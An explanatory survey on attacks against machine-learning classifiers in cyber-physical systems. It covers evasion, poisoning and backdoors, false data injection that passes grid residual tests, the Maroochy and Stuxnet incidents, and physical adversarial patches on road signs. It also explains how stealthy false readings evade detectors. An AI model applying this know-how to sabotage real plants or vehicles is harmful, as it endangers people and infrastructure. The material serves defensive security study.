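# Security of Machine-Learning Classifiers in Cyber-Physical Systems

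## Classifiers inside control loops and what an attacker can reach

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include cars with driver assistance, water plants, power grids and insulin pumps. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term in 2006, according to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021). Automatic control is far older, since the steam governor dates from 1788.

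Many cyber-physical systems now contain classifiers, which are learned models that assign a label to their input, such as "stop sign" or "under attack". Here the term includes object detectors, which find and label things in an image, and anomaly detectors, which learn normal operation and raise an alarm when readings deviate from it. In *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021) surveyed learned models in vehicles, industry, medicine and power grids, and argued that models installed to catch attackers can themselves be attacked.

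Every classifier makes mistakes, but they become a security problem when an attacker deliberately causes them. A compromised model is one whose output an attacker steers through its inputs, its training data, its stored weights (the numbers that training produces) or the machine that runs it. On a photo-sharing site, the result is a wrong caption. In a cyber-physical system, the label may open a valve or keep a brake from engaging, so the attacker may also steer a physical process. Whether that happens depends largely on the rest of the system around the model.

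### The control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle of measuring a process, deciding what to do and acting on it. In Cardenas's five-part diagram, sensors report the state of the physical process to a controller, which sends commands to actuators such as valves and motors, and the actuators change the process. The fifth part, a supervisory computer, monitors the controller and can change its settings. In industry the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, typically many times a second.

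The loop corrects many of its own errors because it measures again after acting. If a valve opens when it should not, the level rises, the next reading shows the rise, and the controller closes the valve. This correction fails when the measurement itself is wrong. If the classifier wrongly labels the level "normal", the controller leaves the valve alone for as long as the label stays wrong, however full the tank is.

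*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) gives a notation for control loops. In control cycle $t$, the system estimates the physical state $x_t$ and issues an action $u_t$, and the process moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$. A sequence of actions is unsafe if carrying it out in a given sequence of states eventually leads to a hazard, meaning a state that can lead to injury, damage or another loss. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on the state in which it is taken. For example, accelerating is harmless on an empty road but dangerous two seconds behind a slower car.

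### Three places for a classifier

Some classifiers do perception, turning raw measurements into a label or an estimate that a controller acts on directly. *SeLoC-ML* (2022) describes a small example in which a vacuum gripper puts workpieces on a conveyor belt, a camera photographs them, and a neural network on a module attached to a Siemens PLC classifies them. The classification is used to send each workpiece to the right next step and remove unidentified objects from the line. Driver assistance works the same way at higher speed. A network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and the cruise control uses that estimate to set the throttle.

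Other classifiers monitor the process and raise alarms. The controller does not depend on their output, which goes to an operator's screen or sometimes triggers an automatic shutdown. A third group supports human decisions, for instance by predicting that a generator will fail within a month.

These roles differ in how much else has to go wrong before an attack on the classifier causes damage. A wrong perception label can be enough by itself, because the controller acts on it. Silencing an alarm causes damage only if another fault or attack disturbs the process, and wrong advice does so only if a person follows it. In practice, the roles can overlap. For example, an anomaly detector that triggers an automatic shutdown is both an alarm and a control input.

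*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the fullest official account of where these models run. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, published it that December with eight partner agencies. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control industrial processes. The guidance sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a standard layering of plant networks from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. The table below lists established and potential uses from CISA, and its last column relates them to the control loop.

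| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations | Supplies the inputs |
| 1 | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained classification models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | Can act on the process directly |
| 2 | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators | Alarm |
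| 3 | Site-wide systems, data archives | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators | Advice |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow optimisation, threat detection on combined plant and office data | Mostly outside the loop |

Level 1 matters most here because a label there can move a valve without human intervention. CISA says only that "some modern PLCs" run such models. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) similarly suggests that AI enters mainly through the engineering tools used to program and commission PLCs, or through vendor-specific interfaces to the control logic, while the PLC itself executes a largely fixed task. Industrial classifiers therefore mostly run alongside the core control program, whereas in a car with camera-based driver assistance the learned model is already inside the control loop.

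### From the physical scene to the actuator

Cardenas identifies eight points of attack on a general control loop: the sensors, the controller, the actuators, the physical process, the supervisory computer, and the three communication paths that link the controller to the sensors, the actuators and the supervisory computer. A classifier adds steps between the sensors and the controller, which gives an attacker more places to interfere.

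An attacker can alter the physical scene without touching any computer, for example by putting stickers on a road sign or a printed patch on the back of a vehicle. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, that it is difficult to make the pattern keep working as distance, viewing angle and light change.

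The attacker can forge the signal at the sensor instead of the scene. Cardenas uses the term transduction attack for physical interference that makes a sensor produce a false reading. Researchers have disturbed a drone's gyroscope with loudspeakers and have used the wires between sensor and controller as unintended antennas. These attacks work even when the device's software has no flaws, and encrypting the link afterwards does not help because the reading is already false.

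An attacker on the communication link can replace, delay or block readings. A classifier that receives readings ten minutes late will still label them correctly, but the labels will describe the system as it was ten minutes earlier.

Preprocessing is a less obvious target. Software usually shrinks an image to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, before a model sees it, and most scaling algorithms use only a small share of the original pixels. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) explains that an attacker who alters only those pixels can produce an image that looks unchanged to a person but becomes a different picture after scaling. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the target size, but nothing about the model. Even a classifier that resisted every other kind of altered image would fail, because it would correctly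 label the attacker's picture instead of the camera's. Scaling methods that give all pixels equal weight prevent the attack. In a running control loop, the attacker would also have to alter the digital image between the camera and the scaler, which is harder than putting a sticker on a sign. It is easier to tamper with training images that come from outside sources.

An attacker can change the model itself by tampering with its training data, its stored weights or the code that trains it. Many builders start from a model that somebody else trained, so the tampering may happen at a supplier.

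An attacker who controls the host computer can overwrite the model's label, or move the threshold above which an anomaly score counts as an alarm, without having to deceive the model. They can also delay the label, and even a correct label is useless to a brake if it arrives after the deadline. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks, which use up a model's time and computing power through its inputs alone. CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of industrial control even when nobody interferes.

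The last points an attacker can reach are the actuator and the link that carries its commands. Cardenas cites work in which electromagnetic interference made a servo motor follow an attacker's commands. An attacker with this kind of access has little reason to attack the model, because they can misdirect the actuator even when the classifier's label is correct. Attacks on classifiers therefore matter most where the scene, the sensor or the training data is easier to reach than the actuator or its command link.

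### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack alters what a finished model sees so that it gives a wrong output. In its classic form it is an optimisation problem. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the true input and $y'$ the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces that label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=y'$$

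Keeping the change $\delta$ small hides it from people. An attacker who alters a road sign also needs a pattern that a printer can reproduce, and one who falsifies a pressure reading needs a value consistent with the temperature and flow that other sensors report.

A poisoning attack alters training data so that the resulting model makes errors. Suppose engineers retrain a plant's anomaly detector every month on recent logs. An attacker who raises the readings slightly during that month may cause the model to classify a dangerous level as normal, and does not need access afterward. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

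A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular mark in the corner of an image. The attacker usually needs access twice, first to plant the behaviour during training and later to show the trigger to the deployed model. Backdoors are hard to find because the model can perform well on every ordinary test.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture, and can calculate how each part of an input affects the output. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Keeping the internals secret gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also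 train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the real target.

How realistic each assumption is depends on the system. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, assume full knowledge of the target, reasoning that an attacker can rent or buy the same car and take it apart, or read the code where it is public. An attacker can't buy a copy of a model trained on one refinery's data, and would already have to be inside the plant's network to query it a thousand times. White-box tests are still useful there as a worst case, since details of the model may not stay secret.

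### Missed detections and false alarms

A classifier that guards against danger can make two kinds of error. In a missed detection, it labels a dangerous state "normal", so neither the controller nor the operator has a reason to act, and the process continues towards the hazard. In a false alarm, it labels a safe state "danger", and the system responds unnecessarily, for example by stopping a production line, shedding electrical load or braking on an open road.

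In a plant that can stop safely, false alarms are often less harmful than missed attacks, but they still disrupt production, and CISA lists operator distraction, further human error and even safety incidents among their effects. A detector that labels its input once a second produces 86,400 labels a day, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand means about 86 false alarms daily. Operators will soon ignore the alarms or switch the detector off, which may be what an attacker who can provoke false alarms wants. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real attacks through. Vassilev and colleagues observe that anomaly detection needs very low rates of both errors, and that trying to achieve both leaves models more open to attack.

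An attacker can target a car by causing a false alarm. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on vehicle sensors, describes a case in which an attacker fools lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into reporting a vehicle that does not exist. To cause hard braking at once, the false vehicle has to appear very close, and faking an object within five metres is still difficult against modern sensors. A false vehicle at medium range can also make the car brake, but it has to move and persist over many frames, since a single false frame is not enough. The tracking software then treats it as real, the prediction software projects its path into the car's own, and the planner brakes. The survey concludes more generally that making the classifier err (component-level success) does not guarantee that the whole system will do something unsafe (system-level success).

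### How long the error has to last

Time to hazard is how long a wrong output must persist before the process becomes unsafe. Zhou and colleagues measure it from the start of an attack to the hazard, and treat it as the maximum time available to detect the attack and respond.

Take an invented tank with a base of 1.5 m². The water stands at 0.8 m and overflows at 1.2 m, and the net inflow is 2.4 m³ an hour. A camera watches the level, and once a second a classifier labels the picture "normal" or "high". On "high" the controller closes the inlet. At 0.8 m the right label is "high", and an attacker makes the classifier answer "normal". With base area $A$, current level $h_0$, overflow level $h_{\max}$ and net inflow $Q$, the time to hazard is

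$$T=\frac{A\,(h_{\max}-h_0)}{Q}=\frac{1.5\times(1.2-0.8)}{2.4}=0.25\ \text{hours},$$

or 15 minutes. That is 900 wrong labels in a row. A single one lets the water rise by less than half a millimetre before the next, correct label closes the inlet. The attacker has fooled the classifier and achieved nothing.

Chance errors almost never produce such a run. If a classifier got one label in a hundred wrong at random, the probability of five errors in a row would be one in ten billion. But an attacker can cause the same error repeatedly, for example by taping a doctored picture in front of the camera so that the classifier gives the same wrong label for all 900 seconds. Cardenas notes that designers of safety equipment have usually assumed independent, non-malicious failures, and that a strategic attacker breaks this assumption. A simple float switch that closes the inlet at 1.1 m would stop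 this flood after about 11 minutes, unless the attacker has also reached the switch.

The starting state matters as much as the error. With the water already at 1.15 m, the same false label needs less than two minutes, so a patient attacker would wait for that moment. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) models systems with several learned parts as state machines and finds that the attacker's best action depends on the defender's current state. *Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (2020) compares the time it takes to detect a process hazard with the time the hazard takes to develop and the time a plant can run outside its safe limits without damage. An attacker who also falsifies the operator's screen lengthens the detection time, and 15 minutes may then pass without anyone going to check the tank.

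A braking decision must be made in far less than 15 minutes. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. In the emergency-braking rules that Chen and colleagues simulated, full braking starts when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) falls below the car's speed divided by 9.8. Here that is about one second, or 10.2 m from the obstacle. Stopping at 9.8 m/s² takes 5.1 m, so if a false "road clear" label suppresses the brake from 10.2 m onwards, even full braking comes too late after about half a second. Their simulation runs 100 control cycles a second, so this is about fifty cycles, and a single wrong output would probably do little here as well. But half a second is too short for a person to step in. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites official Californian figures of 1.75 seconds for a driver to perceive a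 hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to react.

Emergency braking therefore has to be automatic, and whether it works depends heavily on its inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that in some cars the emergency brake may rely on the same neural-network predictions that the attacker has corrupted, while in others it has separate sensors. If the brake and the cruise control use the same predictions, one persistent false label can disable both.

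## Attacks on control systems before learned classifiers, 2000–2012

Persistent false signals damaged physical processes years before control systems used learned classifiers. Two of the best-documented cases are the attacks on a sewage network in Australia and a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. From 2009, researchers also worked out what an attacker who controls the measurements can achieve, and when the physics of the plant limits the attack.

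### The Maroochy sewage attack

Maroochy Shire, about 100 km north of Brisbane, moved its sewage through 142 pumping stations. A small computer at each station switched the pumps on and off, and used a two-way radio network to send alarms to a central computer and receive commands. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. The council turned down his job application the following month.

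*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) reconstructs how he then drove around the district with a laptop, a radio and one of the contractor's station computers, which he had set to the address of a real pumping station. The network accepted his messages as genuine. They changed the stations' settings, so pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact.

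This looked to the operators like a badly installed new system. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software, but the settings kept changing, and at first there were no logs to show why. An engineer then began recording the radio traffic and traced the corrupting messages to "station 14", which was working normally. He renumbered the real station as 3, so any further message from 14 had to be false, but the intruder switched to another number.

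The engineers confirmed on 16 March 2000 that a person was causing the faults, but this did not prevent a spill. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the central computer could no longer control the stations properly, and field crews had to work the pumps by hand. On 26 March they could not keep up, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed. It polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and ran into a tidal canal. Cardenas gives a figure more than three times as high, but both detailed case studies give 800,000 litres. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident, and the contractor spent more than A$500,000.

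Police stopped Boden's car on the evening of 23 April, shortly after someone disabled the alarms at four stations. At his trial he argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have produced some of the messages. The court sentenced him to two years in prison. Queensland Judgments records that the appeal court set aside six of his convictions in 2002 but left the sentence in place.

Boden only had to stop the pumps and suppress the alarms, because sewage keeps arriving whether or not the pumps run. He did not need to deceive a sensor or a model.

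### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that a Belarusian security company found on machines in Iran in June 2010, concealed what it was doing, whereas Boden's interference had shown up as faults. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) summarises how the worm worked. It spread between Windows computers over local networks and on USB sticks, so it could reach machines with no internet connection. On each computer, it looked for the software that engineers use to program a certain make of PLC. If it found that software, it reprogrammed the PLC and overwrote chosen process variables every five seconds; otherwise it did nothing. The effect of such a change depends on what the PLC is connected to, so the attackers must have studied one particular installation in detail.

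Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz. Its better-known version broke centrifuges by running their motors at the wrong speeds. The Langner Group's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes an earlier and much more complex version designed to damage the rotors by overpressure.

Stuxnet also intercepted the requests that engineers' computers sent to the PLC and could alter the data that came back, so anyone who inspected the PLC's program saw none of the added code. Centrifuges therefore broke while the control system appeared to operators to be working as programmed.

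It is less clear how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (2010) reports that up to ten percent of the centrifuges failed each year in normal operation. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, but stayed far below the machines' design capacity. Stuxnet probably slowed the programme, but the output figures alone aren't enough to determine by how much.

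### The residual test

Cárdenas and colleagues concluded that attackers can hide their code but cannot avoid disturbing the physical process, since disturbing it is their goal. Defenders can therefore check whether the readings are physically plausible. Power engineers had been doing this since the 1970s to catch faulty meters.

A grid's control centre receives readings from $m$ meters, written as a vector $z$. From these it estimates $n$ state variables $x$, typically the voltage angles at the points where lines meet. There are usually more meters than unknowns. A linear approximation called the DC power flow model relates the two:

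$$z = Hx + e$$

The matrix $H$ follows from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines, and $e$ is measurement error. The control centre calculates the state that best fits the readings,

$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz,$$

where $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. It then works out what each meter should have shown if $\hat{x}$ were the true state. The difference, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the residual. If its length $\|r\|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the software reports bad data. Engineers choose $\tau$ to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. When meter errors follow a normal distribution, the squared residual (scaled by the meters' accuracy) follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so they can look the threshold up.

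If three equally accurate gauges measure a quantity whose true value is 10, without noise, then $H$ is a column of three ones and the estimate $\hat{x}$ is the average of the readings. When an attacker adds 2 to the first reading, the readings become 12, 10 and 10, and the estimate rises to 10.67. The residual is (1.33, −0.67, −0.67), with a length of 1.63. With a threshold of 1, the test raises an alarm, and the largest entry of the residual correctly identifies the first gauge as the altered one.

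### False data injection

If the attacker adds 2 to all three gauge readings, each becomes 12, the estimate is 12, and the residual is zero. The estimate is now further from the true value than before, but the test does not detect the error.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for any system of the form $z = Hx + e$. The attacker picks an error $c$ to introduce into the estimate and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The estimate becomes

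$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c,$$

and the residual becomes

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

Adding $Hc$ to the readings moves the estimate by exactly $c$ and leaves the residual unchanged. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however strict the threshold. The test checks whether the readings are consistent with one another, and the false readings are consistent because $Hc$ is the change the meters would have shown if the state had really moved by $c$. Learned anomaly detectors later had the same difficulty with false readings that are plausible together.

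Even an attack that triggers the alarm can succeed. If the attacker adds 2 to only two of the gauges, the residual is (0.67, 0.67, −1.33). Its length is again 1.63, but its largest entry now belongs to the gauge the attacker left alone. A common clean-up procedure removes the reading with the largest residual and runs the test again. Here it would remove the correct reading, leaving two gauges that both read 12. Power engineers knew that related errors could mislead this procedure and had developed better ways to identify bad readings. But Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of these methods still relied on the residual test to decide whether any readings were bad.

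The attacker has to know $H$ and be able to alter every meter whose entry in $Hc$ is not zero, but does not need to know the state of the grid, because $a$ does not depend on $z$. Both requirements are hard to meet. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the layout of a grid changes frequently with maintenance and breakdowns, that normally only the control centre has the current version, and that many meters are in guarded substations.

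They also proved that an attacker who controls more than $m-n$ meters can always find an undetectable attack, whichever meters those are. With three gauges and one unknown, $m-n$ is 2, so the attacker needs all three gauges, and protecting any one of them prevents an undetectable attack. A large grid is more exposed than this example suggests because each state variable directly affects only a few nearby meters. Most entries of $H$ are therefore zero, and a well-chosen attack can alter only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually insert a chosen error into one state variable by altering 10 meters.

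The simulations showed that the attack could produce a wrong estimate, but not that it could cause a blackout. In 2009 Liu and colleagues warned that later processing might amplify the error, with catastrophic results. They were more cautious in their 2011 version, noting that the impact depends on how the control centre uses the estimate, that experienced operators may notice something odd, and that the DC model becomes inaccurate for large grids.

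### Which sensor endangers a reactor

Cárdenas and colleagues studied how false readings affected the physical process. They simulated a simplified Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard test problem in process control, in which two gases react in a 122 m³ vessel to form a liquid. The pressure is normally 2,700 kPa, and above 3,000 kPa the equipment may be damaged or explode.

The simulated attacker had access to one sensor at a time and wanted to push the pressure over its limit. The false values had to stay within the sensor's range, since ordinary fault detection easily catches anything outside it. The most effective false value was the lowest or highest in the range, but even that was dangerous for only one of the three sensors.

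| Signal | What the controller received | Real pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | Lowest possible value | Passed 3,000 kPa after about 20 hours |
| Share of one ingredient in the vented gas | Highest possible value for 30 hours | Stayed below 3,000 kPa, and the plant recovered afterwards |
| Production rate | Lowest or highest possible value | Stayed at a safe level |
| Blocked readings | Last genuine value for 20 hours | Never exceeded 2,900 kPa in 20 runs |

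When the controller receives a false low pressure reading, it closes the gas vent valve to raise the pressure. The real pressure then climbs while the reading stays low. Blocking the reading has much less effect, because the controller keeps using the last genuine value, which is nearly right if the plant was running steadily.

The study presented these results as a risk assessment. It defined risk as the average loss, $\sum_i p_i L_i$, where $p_i$ is the likelihood that an attacker compromises sensor $i$ and $L_i$ is the resulting loss. To keep the analysis simple, the study assumed the same likelihood for every sensor instead of estimating it, and ranked the sensors by loss alone. Attacks that could make the plant unsafe ranked above those that could not. By this measure, a plant with money to harden only one sensor should choose the pressure sensor, and should worry more about falsified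 readings than blocked ones. This was an early attempt to set security priorities by what an attack does to the process, whereas most earlier work had focused on keeping intruders out.

The ranking also depended on the model. Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, repeated the exercise on the full version of the plant, which has more control loops and a different control strategy. They used milder false values, taken from the range seen in normal but disturbed operation, but falsifying any one of 13 of the 16 sensors could still force a shutdown. A false high temperature reading caused one in about 20 minutes. The pressure sensor, first on the 2011 list, was the slowest at eight hours. An attacker who falsified the pressure for two hours at a time, with eight-hour breaks, achieved nothing, because the controller restored normal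 pressure within three hours. All these times are to a forced shutdown, which is expensive but protective, and not to an explosion.

### Checking readings against commands

The 2011 study also evaluated a stronger form of the residual test. In the grid, the test compares the readings with an estimate computed from those same readings, which the attacker has altered. Cárdenas and colleagues instead used a linear model of the plant to predict the reactor's readings $\hat{y}$ from the controller's commands, so changing all the sensors together does not shift the prediction to match.

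The detector adds up the gap between each received reading $\tilde{y}$ and its prediction over time:

$$S(k) = \max\big(0,\; S(k-1) + |\tilde{y}(k) - \hat{y}(k)| - b\big)$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds $\tau$. The constant $b$ is roughly the average gap in normal operation, so $S$ keeps falling back towards zero unless something is wrong. For the pressure sensor, $b$ was 4.1 and $\tau$ was 10,000. With the chosen settings, the detector caught attacks within a couple of hours and gave no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs of 40 hours each. That delay was acceptable because the reactor takes a long time to become dangerous.

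An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can still avoid detection, but only by keeping the false readings close to the predictions. A constant error that goes undetected for $n$ steps can be at most $\tau/n + b$. Over 10,000 steps, that is 5.1 kPa, while the normal pressure is 300 kPa below the safety limit. The most effective strategy began with tiny errors and introduced large ones at the end. The detector missed such attacks, but the pressure stayed safe even when the attacker controlled all three sensors.

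This reactor is a favourable case because it reacts slowly and behaves much as the linear model predicts. According to the paper, many large plants are less resilient. The method also needs a true record of the commands that reached the process, which a detector would not have had if it got its data through a PLC infected with Stuxnet.

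## Altered inputs and poisoned training data reach physical systems, 2013–2018

Liu, Ning and Reiter could calculate undetectable meter readings because they knew the equations that a grid's control centre uses. A trained neural network is also a set of equations, so an attacker who has its weights can calculate inputs that mislead it. Spammers had already beaten learned filters by hand in the early 2000s, by adding harmless words to their messages. From 2013, researchers found that image classifiers fail after changes too small for a person to notice. They argued for the next five years about whether such changes would work on a real object filmed by a moving camera.

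### Why a tiny change can flip a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the picture closest to a given one that a network would label as something else. This is the minimisation problem given earlier for evasion attacks, with the added condition that every pixel stays within its normal range of 0 to 1. The exact problem is too hard for a large network, so they solved an approximate version:

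$$\min_{r}\ c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)\quad \text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the original picture with $m$ pixel values, $r$ is the change and $l$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss is small when the network assigns $l$ a high probability, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty on the size of the change.

Szegedy and colleagues' method of making small, calculated changes to images worked on every picture and network they tried. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich" although they looked unchanged. The typical change to a pixel was about 0.7% of its range. Random noise does far less harm. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got half of them right, but it got none right after calculated changes about one-sixteenth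 as large.

Pictures made to fool one network also fooled others, including some trained on different data, so an attacker can practise on a substitute model. Among six digit classifiers, the share of pictures made to fool one that also fooled another ranged from 2% to 87%.

At first, researchers suspected that deep networks were too irregular, with odd pockets of error between the training examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too simple. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may change each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is to move each one up or down according to the sign of its weight. The total then changes by

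$$\epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is now the average size of a weight. The limit on each input stays the same, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs.

A hypothetical classifier labels a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels "stop sign" if its score, the weighted sum of the pixel values, is above zero. Each of the 10,000 weights is either 0.1 or −0.1. A photograph of a stop sign scores 5. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If every change lowers the score, it drops by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, to −5, and the label flips. In an image of only 100 pixels, the same change would lower the score by 0.1. Random changes of the same size to all 10,000 pixels would also typically move the score by about 0.1, because they would mostly cancel out.

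A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it has a gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues used only the sign of the gradient:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the error that training is meant to reduce, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. This "fast gradient sign method" takes one calculation instead of a long search. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to a quarter of the pixel range, it caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a network of the same kind on both original and altered images cut the error rate to 17.9%, although the network was still highly confident when it was wrong.

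The linear argument is exact for linear classifiers but less certain for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's output from an ordinary image to its altered version and found more bends in that direction than in random ones. This contradicts the assumption that the network is nearly linear between the two images, although the attack works even if that assumption is wrong.

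### From image files to photographs

All of these attacks fed an image file straight into the model. Until 2016, nobody knew whether such small changes would still fool a model after being photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed clean and altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, under normal indoor lighting and from roughly straight on. Software cropped each picture out of the photograph, and the researchers gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into everyday categories.

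The table shows their results for 102 randomly chosen images per method, with changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. The two iterative methods apply the fast method many times, making a small change each time, and the second changes the image toward the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | Correct labels, altered file | Correct labels, photograph of altered image | Successful alterations undone by printing and photographing |
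|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

For comparison, the network correctly labelled 71% to 80% of the photographs of clean images. The attack that worked best on digital files worked least well once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the iterative methods depend on finely matched pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. They had not tried to allow for the camera, so they regarded their success rates as a minimum. Some printed images also fooled a phone app that used a different model.

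Altered images are much more effective against a classifier when the changes allow for the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images, calculating the changes from the model's answers to the photographed prints. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases, and the changes were usually still imperceptible.

### Would a moving car be fooled?

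As a car approaches a road sign, its camera photographs the sign at many sizes and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that an altered sign would fool the car only within a narrow range of distances, so a majority vote over recent frames would give the correct label.

Researchers altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector that draws a box around each thing it labels. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which they considered equivalent to photographing a full-size sign from a few metres away. With an iterative attack, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 m, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 m, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had no visible effect at that distance.

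That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an attack can do little further damage to a detector that already misses 72% of normal signs. Greater distance did not always weaken the attack. At 0.5 m, the detection rate for signs altered by the fast method to fool a traffic-sign classifier was 70% of the rate for unaltered signs, but at 1.5 m it was only 23%. Lu and colleagues thought the coarser pattern of these alterations was more visible from further away.

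They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO rarely missed the altered signs. It labelled one of them a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the other frames.

No one had designed these attacks to work from more than one position. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could make an object that was misleading from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, altered images might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

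Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by including the viewpoints in the optimisation. Instead of fooling the model on one picture, they searched for a surface pattern $x'$ that would fool it on average over a whole range of views:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y'\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Each $t$ is one way the object might appear to the camera, with its own distance, rotation and lighting, drawn at random from the range $T$. The first term rewards patterns that make the model confident of the wrong label $y'$. The second term penalises visible differences $d$ from the original object, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

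"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (2018) describes a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern designed to fool an image classifier from many viewpoints. In 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. It labelled a 3D-printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs. Changes in viewpoint therefore do not reliably protect a classifier, at least against an attacker who knows the model. They do make the attack harder to hide, because a pattern that works across a wider range of views generally has to be more visible.

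### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar method to full-size road signs. They calculated each pattern from photographs of signs at various distances and angles and from artificially altered images. The pattern had to stay on the sign, since an attacker cannot alter the background, and it had to use colours that a printer could reproduce. Some patterns covered the whole sign like a poster, while others were black and white stickers that resembled graffiti.

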